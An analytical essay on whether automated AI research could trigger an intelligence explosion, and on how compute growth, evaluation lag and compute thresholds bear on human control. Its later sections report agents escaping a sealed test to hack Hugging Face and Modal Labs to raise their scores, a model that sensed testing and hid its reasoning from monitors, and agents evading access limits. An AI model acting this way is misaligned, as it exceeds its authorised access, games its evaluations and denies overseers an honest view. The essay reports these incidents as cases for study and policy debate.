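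The evidence from human evolution is suggestive but limited. People build on what earlier generations learned, so much of our advantage over chimpanzees may come from language and culture rather than from steady returns on better brains. Better brains also didn't make natural selection any better at improving brains, so human evolution is not an example of the feedback Good described.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom reduced the problem to a formula:

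growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort spent improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once an AI supplies most of the effort, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, and faster if recalcitrance falls. But nobody had a unit for either quantity, so nobody could use this model to make a forecast.

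### When progress accelerates

Researchers now usually replace intelligence with algorithmic efficiency, A, which they can at least estimate. They borrow a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth:

growth rate of A ∝ (research effort)^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much faster research goes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and λ is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as methods improve. The returns to research are r = λ/β.

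Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If better methods halve the computation needed to run one AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. Research effort is then proportional to A, so the formula becomes

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, which means that r is larger than 1, every improvement in A raises the growth rate. If r is exactly 1, A keeps growing at the same rate, and if r is below 1, growth slows. The table shows this for λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes three months:

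| Time for A to double | β = 0.5 (r = 2) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Second | 2.1 months | 3 months | 3.6 months |
| Third | 1.5 months | 3 months | 4.2 months |
| Tenth | 4 days | 3 months | 14 months |
| All ten together | 9.9 months | 30 months | 74 months |

With r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would take 3 ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 10 months, after which A would be infinite. With r = 0.8, each takes 1.19 times as long as the one before, but ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, would still take only about six years.

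No real process can reach the infinite limit. With r = 2, the 20th doubling would take three hours and the 30th less than six minutes, whereas a frontier training run can take three months or more. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) adds that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. As methods approach their physical limits, r must fall below 1. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

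This is why writers who seem to disagree about an "intelligence explosion" sometimes mean different things by the term. Cunningham and colleagues use it for growth to infinity in a finite time, which can't literally happen. Chan and colleagues use it for years of progress compressed into months, which only requires r to stay above 1 for a while.

### Counting the automated researchers

The number of AI researchers could be enormous from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so

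10^13 tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

With a factor of ten allowed either way, the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, leading AI companies employ thousands. The calculation uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, leaving none for customers. It also assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than current models.

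If new methods make training more efficient, a company gets more capable systems, not more copies. Chan and colleagues assume for simplicity that this raises research effort in the same proportion, but they call the assumption potentially questionable. Even a very large number of mediocre researchers might never do the work of one genius. If so, gains in capability would raise research effort by more than they do in the model.

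The model also assumes full automation from the start, but the last tasks may be the hardest to automate. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go at most ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates technology's efficiency gains, which increase the research each unit of compute can do, from its capability gains, which shrink the share of tasks that only people can do.

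Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), which extends Cotra's forecast, had already modelled partial automation, with AI systems gradually taking over tasks in both AI research and the wider economy. His median estimate for the length of a takeoff, measured from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them, was about three years. The 2023 model includes better chips and higher spending as well as better software, as Davidson and Houlden explain in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their 2025 model leaves out hardware and covers the software feedback in more detail, including the initial jump in speed and the distance to the limits of software.

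### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can calculate r from past data if progress has been steady. Growth in research effort must then have just offset the increasing difficulty, so r equals the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of effort, both measured as logarithms. For example, if efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles, r is ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.6.

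*Estimating Idea Production* (Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, 2024) sets out more careful ways to do this and applies them to cases including software. Eth and Davidson (2025) drew heavily on the same group's estimates in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and concluded that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows, which puts r above 1. The estimates Epoch AI collected lie on both sides of 1.

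In 2025, Ho and Parker Whitfill published newer estimates for three areas of AI research. The central values are between 1.2 and 1.9, but only one of the 90% intervals (0.73 to 2.1, 0.38 to 2.7, and 1.07 to 3.2) is entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues averaged these results, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and calculated how quickly progress could speed up. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They assumed that the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the present rate. For progress to become ten times as fast, A has to double about 8.5 times. Nine doublings take

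4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This result looks too fast because λ is so high. With λ = 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although they would presumably duplicate some of one another's work. If λ were 0.5 and r stayed the same, β would be 0.36 and each doubling of efficiency would take 91% as long as the last. Progress would become ten times as fast after about 44 months and 24 doublings, which is a 17-million-fold gain in efficiency. Methods might reach their limits long before then. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on λ − β.

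The data behind r are also poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area. A narrow definition of an area leaves out neighbouring fields that contributed ideas, and a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. Either error can bias r if the group wrongly left out or included grew at a different rate from the rest.

The rate of algorithmic progress is an even larger source of uncertainty. Eth and Davidson point out that existing estimates of r rely on Epoch AI's figure of about 3× a year for efficiency gains. If the true rate is 10×, r roughly doubles under the simple formula. But all these estimates come from a period when compute also grew quickly. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger training runs, in which case the estimates of r would be too high.

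After reviewing this evidence, Ho, who made the 10× guess, thought an explosion was less likely than he had before, because he expects compute to be a strong bottleneck. He still put the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year at about 15%.

### Experiments need chips too

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a company with a million times as many researchers would not have a million times as many chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far researchers and compute can substitute for each other. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is large, more researchers can make up for less compute, but when it is near zero, more of one is almost useless without more of the other, as with bus drivers and buses.

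Whitfill and Wu found that the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on an assumption that can't be tested with those data. In their baseline model, researchers and compute are strong substitutes, so a shortage of compute wouldn't necessarily stop an intelligence explosion. Their other model assumes that useful experiments get larger as frontier training runs do. In that model the elasticity of substitution (σ) is about zero, so extra researchers could hardly make up for a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu also had to estimate research compute and wages from limited information.

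More efficient methods don't necessarily remove the problem. They reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given quality, but if they improve frontier training just as much, a realistic test still needs the same fraction of a frontier run's compute.

The dispute is therefore largely about whether small experiments predict the results of large ones. Hoffmann and colleagues used small experiments to choose a good design for Chinchilla, but Kaplan and colleagues had earlier drawn the wrong rule from theirs. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. There may be better ways to extrapolate, and automated researchers could look for them, but they would need some large runs to check whether the predictions were right.

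Scale-dependent innovations create a separate need for compute, because they may save little until someone uses them in a large run. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If training compute (T) stays fixed, better algorithms help until A equals T, and after that they add nothing, however many researchers there are. Real algorithms are unlikely to hit such a hard limit, but Forethought estimates that algorithmic efficiency would have grown only about half as fast in the past if training compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

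Past progress may be a poor guide to a future in which compute stops growing. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were building larger models, and they might have looked for other methods if compute had been fixed. Forethought also argues that each increase in compute may make new methods useful. If so, and if an explosion began after much larger training runs had become normal, there could be more left to discover than past progress suggests. The finding weakens the existing estimates of r more clearly than it lowers the chance of an explosion.

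Compute could also grow. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which companies can spend on chips. This second feedback loop is slower because chips and data centres take years to build, but it could relieve the compute shortage.

### A million researchers at once

Research is also hard to divide. A factory that doubles all its inputs can do the same thing twice and produce twice as much, but two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) builds on this difference. The standard model allows for some duplication through λ but still implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in ten minutes.

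Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, thinks that the tools of the day limit how many researchers can work usefully at once. He calls these tools parallelization technology. They include software that coordinates teams of AI agents, and simulators that let engineers test many changes to a factory at the same time. The outcome then depends on how fast this technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard result holds.
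- If it improves more slowly than effort but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Experiments have a similar limit. Each training step depends on the result of the one before. More chips therefore allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods make a long experiment finish sooner. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient training shortens the runs. A company can also keep improving an existing model with post-training instead of training a new one.

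AIs doing research should be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy starts with everything the original knows, and copies can share code and results without years of teaching. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He still expects automated research to produce an explosion of technology, and mainly doubts that historical growth rates can show when it will happen.

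Progress could also accelerate in only some kinds of work. AI systems already do well at tasks with quick, clear measures of success, such as making a program run faster. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this could produce temporary growth spurts. If two processes each use half the compute in a training run, making only one more efficient can at most halve the run's total compute. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other work.

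### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Rapid progress alone doesn't prove that the feedback has begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this feedback to the spread of a disease and calculates a reproduction number, which is above 1 when each improvement leads to enough further improvement to more than offset the rising difficulty. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be fast for other reasons while the number is below 1. Researchers therefore need to know how much AI contributes to the work, but most of the figures come from AI companies' reports about themselves.

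Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in early 2025. It also measures how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, with people supervising only at a high level. By this measure, Claude's share rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact figure should be treated with caution, but rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

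Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. The two findings are compatible, because even if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly.

OpenAI's figures are also mixed. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. This shows that OpenAI finds the models useful, but it doesn't measure how much faster its research goes. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra still fails some debugging problems that OpenAI's experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

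Cunningham and colleagues tried to turn such evidence into a test, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. On this index, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They estimate that efficiency and research inputs have both grown about 3× a year, so the returns to research are about 1. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must therefore also double research effort:

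ln 2 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 0.15, or about 15% more research effort per point

They then estimated the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. In 2026, Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive:

ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09, or about 9% per point

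By this calculation, AI was not yet speeding up its own development enough to keep progress accelerating. That would have required productivity to rise about 12-fold over the 16 points, rather than fourfold.

Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4% per point. Those gains are also self-reported, and a controlled experiment with early-2025 tools found that experienced programmers became less productive when they used AI. The 9% also combines data on two models, since the Anthropic survey was about Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

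The 15% threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grew 10× a year, as Ho guesses, and research inputs still grew 3×, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the 9% estimate. If research inputs have grown faster than 3×, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase in one of them suggests, the threshold would rise again. So the calculation can't establish whether AI companies are above or below the threshold.

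The direction of change is clearer. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, because recent models help researchers far more than early ones did. In one Anthropic comparison, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Chan and colleagues also think newer systems are approaching the threshold, but they rely on the same calculation, and some of these researchers work for OpenAI and Anthropic.

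AI companies could settle much of this with data they already have, such as how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models. They could also randomly assign teams different amounts of compute and AI labour, then compare their progress. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same training problem for a fixed time, to find the point at which adding agents stops helping.

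## What the trends mean for human control, 2023 to 2026

People who worry that growing computing power will weaken human control usually have one of three concerns. AI systems may become more capable than the people who oversee them, they may improve faster than testers and lawmakers can respond, or dangerous capabilities may spread to developers whom nobody supervises. Any of these could happen without the other two, and the evidence for each is different.

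### Fast minds and many copies

Bostrom gave the standard argument about capability in *Superintelligence*. He wrote that processors are faster than neurons, and that signals in a computer can travel at close to the speed of light, while nerve fibres carry them at up to 120 metres a second. A mind running on such hardware might therefore think much faster than a person. At 10,000 times human speed, Bostrom wrote, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Its owner could also copy it. Amodei made a similar argument in a January 2026 essay. According to Quartz, the essay repeatedly describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of systems smarter than Nobel laureates and working at machine speed.

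The difference in speed between AI models and people is so far much smaller than the difference in speed between their hardware. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 75 words a second, about 20 times as fast as a person reads. The number of copies matters more. Chan and colleagues estimate 10^13 tokens a day for OpenAI. A person who reads for eight hours gets through about 130,000 tokens, so reading them all would take about 75 million people. Human overseers can only check samples or rely on other AI systems to check the output.

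But more computation does not by itself give a system goals or power. A supercomputer that forecasts the weather has no plans of its own. Bostrom himself argued that intelligence and goals are independent, although he thought almost any goal would give a very capable system a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Power also depends on access to money, accounts and machines. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Sayash Kapoor emphasize this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control without technical breakthroughs. Velikov's summary of the essay lists their methods, including auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and giving a system only the access it needs for its task.

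Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more computation always brings more ability. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Enormous amounts of calculation help in chess, but they think good forecasters with simple software already get almost all they can from the available data.

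In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents reached the internet and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to raise their scores. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although they were meant to be isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not realize that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

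Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Training had made them try hard to do well on tests, and that goal was enough to lead them to attack. The incident also weakens the distinction between capability and power, because an agent good at breaking into computers can get access that nobody gave it. But Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that known security methods would have prevented the attack. They also point out that the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

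People can control a system more capable than themselves only if they can check what it is doing, and checking is getting harder. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the safety tests of GPT-6 Astra. About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, so it might not have behaved as well outside the tests. When the testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less of that reasoning down. Rodriguez says the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

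### Tests and laws that fall behind

Another problem with capability tests is that models outgrow them. A test that every model passes gives only a lower bound on each model's ability. METR said in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that level. Longer tasks are slow to prepare because skilled people must first complete them to establish how long they take. If horizons double every four months, roughly the recent pace, testers will need tasks of about 128 hours within a year, and each human attempt will take more than three working weeks.

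Lawmaking is even slower. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. At 5× a year, the training compute of leading language models grew about 200-fold in that time. The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-4, so lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He writes that in four years, models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

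Companies can act faster than legislatures, and in 2026 several paused some of their AI training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause model training. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning on its latest models and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access during training, OpenAI paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

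These pauses show that developers can stop when they find a problem. But most of the pauses followed an incident, and each company decided for itself when to start again. Rodriguez explains that companies can't be expected to hold back for long because a company that waits may lose customers, investors and researchers to its competitors. None wants to slow down first, even if all of them think a slowdown would make AI safer. In 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

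### Calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It says that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signers want to be able to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but the letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

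Even the signers who want a slowdown may not want progress to be slower than it is today. One of them, Dean W. Ball, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). He wants to limit the acceleration he expects from automated research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further, saying that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

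Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The other two proposals need the agreement of competitors and governments. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

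A common objection is that a slowdown would help other countries catch up. Amodei partly shares this worry and has warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States (reported in Willison, 2026). The letter's proposed answer is an international effort, but a country could join and keep training in secret, so any agreement would need a way to detect large training runs.

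Other critics worry more about who would be in charge. When Amodei published a post on models whose parameters anyone can download, some readers saw concentrated power as the real danger and objected to Anthropic deciding which ideas were too risky, according to The AI Daily Brief. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, drastic measures designed for superintelligent machines would make things much worse by increasing inequality and concentrating power.

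One commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes supports a speed limit but has no idea how anyone would measure the speed. Training compute would be the obvious measure, but most leading companies no longer publish enough information to estimate it. A limit on compute also would not restrict algorithmic progress.

### Whether slow adoption leaves time

Narayanan and Kapoor think the speed of capability growth matters much less than this debate assumes. In their view, AI affects society only after companies have turned a method into useful products, people have learned to use them, and organisations and laws have adapted, and each step can happen only so fast. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan says the effects will take decades, though he expects them to be as large as those of electricity. This would give institutions many chances to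 intervene, mostly when people put AI to use.

There is some evidence that AI adoption is slow. Almost a year after OpenAI released reasoning models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

The ChatGPT example can also support the opposite conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing between models automatically, so a single product change removed an obstacle that had lasted nearly a year. Adoption has also been fast inside AI companies, where it would matter most if AI speeds up its own development.

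*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects more generally that gradual effects don't prove a technology is like earlier ones, since a slow transformation can still lead to a completely new situation. This is a fair point about the long run, but it doesn't refute the claim that a slow transformation gives people more time to react.

The Hugging Face attack is a bigger problem for their argument because it happened during testing, before anyone had adopted the agents. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted this in September 2026. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

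They still think the incident supports their view that warning signs will appear before disasters, because the agents' behaviour became public and caused an outcry while it was still doing relatively little damage. They also still favour control, which means limiting what a system can do whatever its goals are, over alignment, which means giving it the right goals. In 2025 they wrote that control without alignment didn't seem particularly hard. Now they say control is not a solved problem and will keep pace with capabilities only if companies invest in better methods, turn existing research into usable tools and make sure their staff use them. They would make companies liable for what their agents do.

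That is a considerable retreat from their earlier view of how easy control will be, but they still think control is possible. Their case also depends on people staying involved. Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that people will remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every clearly specified task, because much essential work lies between those tasks. He considers this bottleneck necessary for control and thinks fully automated AI research could remove it. He would rather governments regulate that kind of automation than limit training compute.

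### Compute thresholds and how they erode

Existing laws nevertheless use training compute to decide which models need extra supervision. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, but they can't test a model's abilities until it is at least partly trained. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risks" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold and change the threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

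Algorithmic progress steadily weakens a fixed threshold. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in

ln 10 / ln g years

This is what happens to a capability that first took 10^25 FLOP:

| Growth in efficiency per year | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after three years | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 6.7 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 5.7 |
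| 3× | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.1 |
| 10× | 10^24 | 10^22 | 1.0 |

The cost falls faster because chips improve too. Judging by what Anthropic said about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost roughly $10 million in early 2025. If efficiency grows 3× a year and chip price-performance 1.49×, the same capability would cost about $110,000 three years later, or about $3,000 if efficiency grows 10× a year. These figures may be too low for small developers if the best innovations save less compute at small scale, as Gundlach's experiments suggest.

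More and more models pass any fixed compute threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2030, its slower scenario gives 61 and its faster one 528. Regulators could raise the threshold to keep the number manageable, but they would then no longer supervise some models at least as capable as the ones that first worried them.

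A compute threshold meant to catch new capabilities when they first appear should rise with the largest training runs. It can't also catch every model with a particular dangerous capability, because that requires a threshold that falls as algorithms improve, which will eventually cover too many developers to supervise. Some dangerous models may never come near either threshold. An early version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and similar programs could help someone design a biological weapon.

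### The same gains move the frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a reason to think thresholds can still be useful. It separates two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets each developer reach a higher level with the same money. Because this also helps the largest developers, they normally stay ahead and discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Supervising a few companies can therefore reveal most new dangers early, though it can't stop them from spreading later.

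The time before a capability spreads can be estimated from the difference in budgets. Suppose a smaller developer has a hundredth of the leader's budget and uses equally good methods. If the cost of a capability falls 4.47× a year (3 × 1.49), the smaller developer reaches it

ln 100 / ln 4.47 ≈ 3.1 years

after the leader. If efficiency grows 10× a year, the delay is only 1.7 years. Leaders can lengthen it by keeping their best methods secret. They can also end it at once by publishing a model's parameters, and a thief who steals the parameters has the same effect.

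The leader's advantage can also shrink. Once a model does a task about as well as anyone needs, more compute hardly helps, and smaller developers catch up. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. But in direct competition, such as trading or law, even a small remaining advantage can be valuable.

Pilz and colleagues want governments and leading developers to use the delay to prepare defences. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to governments. The developers could then use their more advanced models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Cloud companies could check who rents large numbers of chips. To guard against biological weapons, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and control laboratory equipment, so that knowledge alone would not be enough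 to cause harm.

Good defences may not always need the most advanced model. The AI Daily Brief notes that an open Chinese model helped Hugging Face fend off OpenAI's agents. But where attack is much easier than defence, even the best model may not help enough. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that can't find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. They think governments may have to restrict development itself in such cases.

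A pause by the leading developers would give everyone more time before the next dangerous capability appears, but it wouldn't stop existing ones from spreading. It would also reduce the leaders' advantage over everyone who kept working. In the example above, a six-month pause would use up about a sixth of the leader's advantage if efficiency grows 3× a year, and almost a third if it grows 10×. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect a coordinated pause to work only while few developers can build dangerous models. A longer pause would need worldwide agreement and close supervision of computing power, and even those might not be enough.
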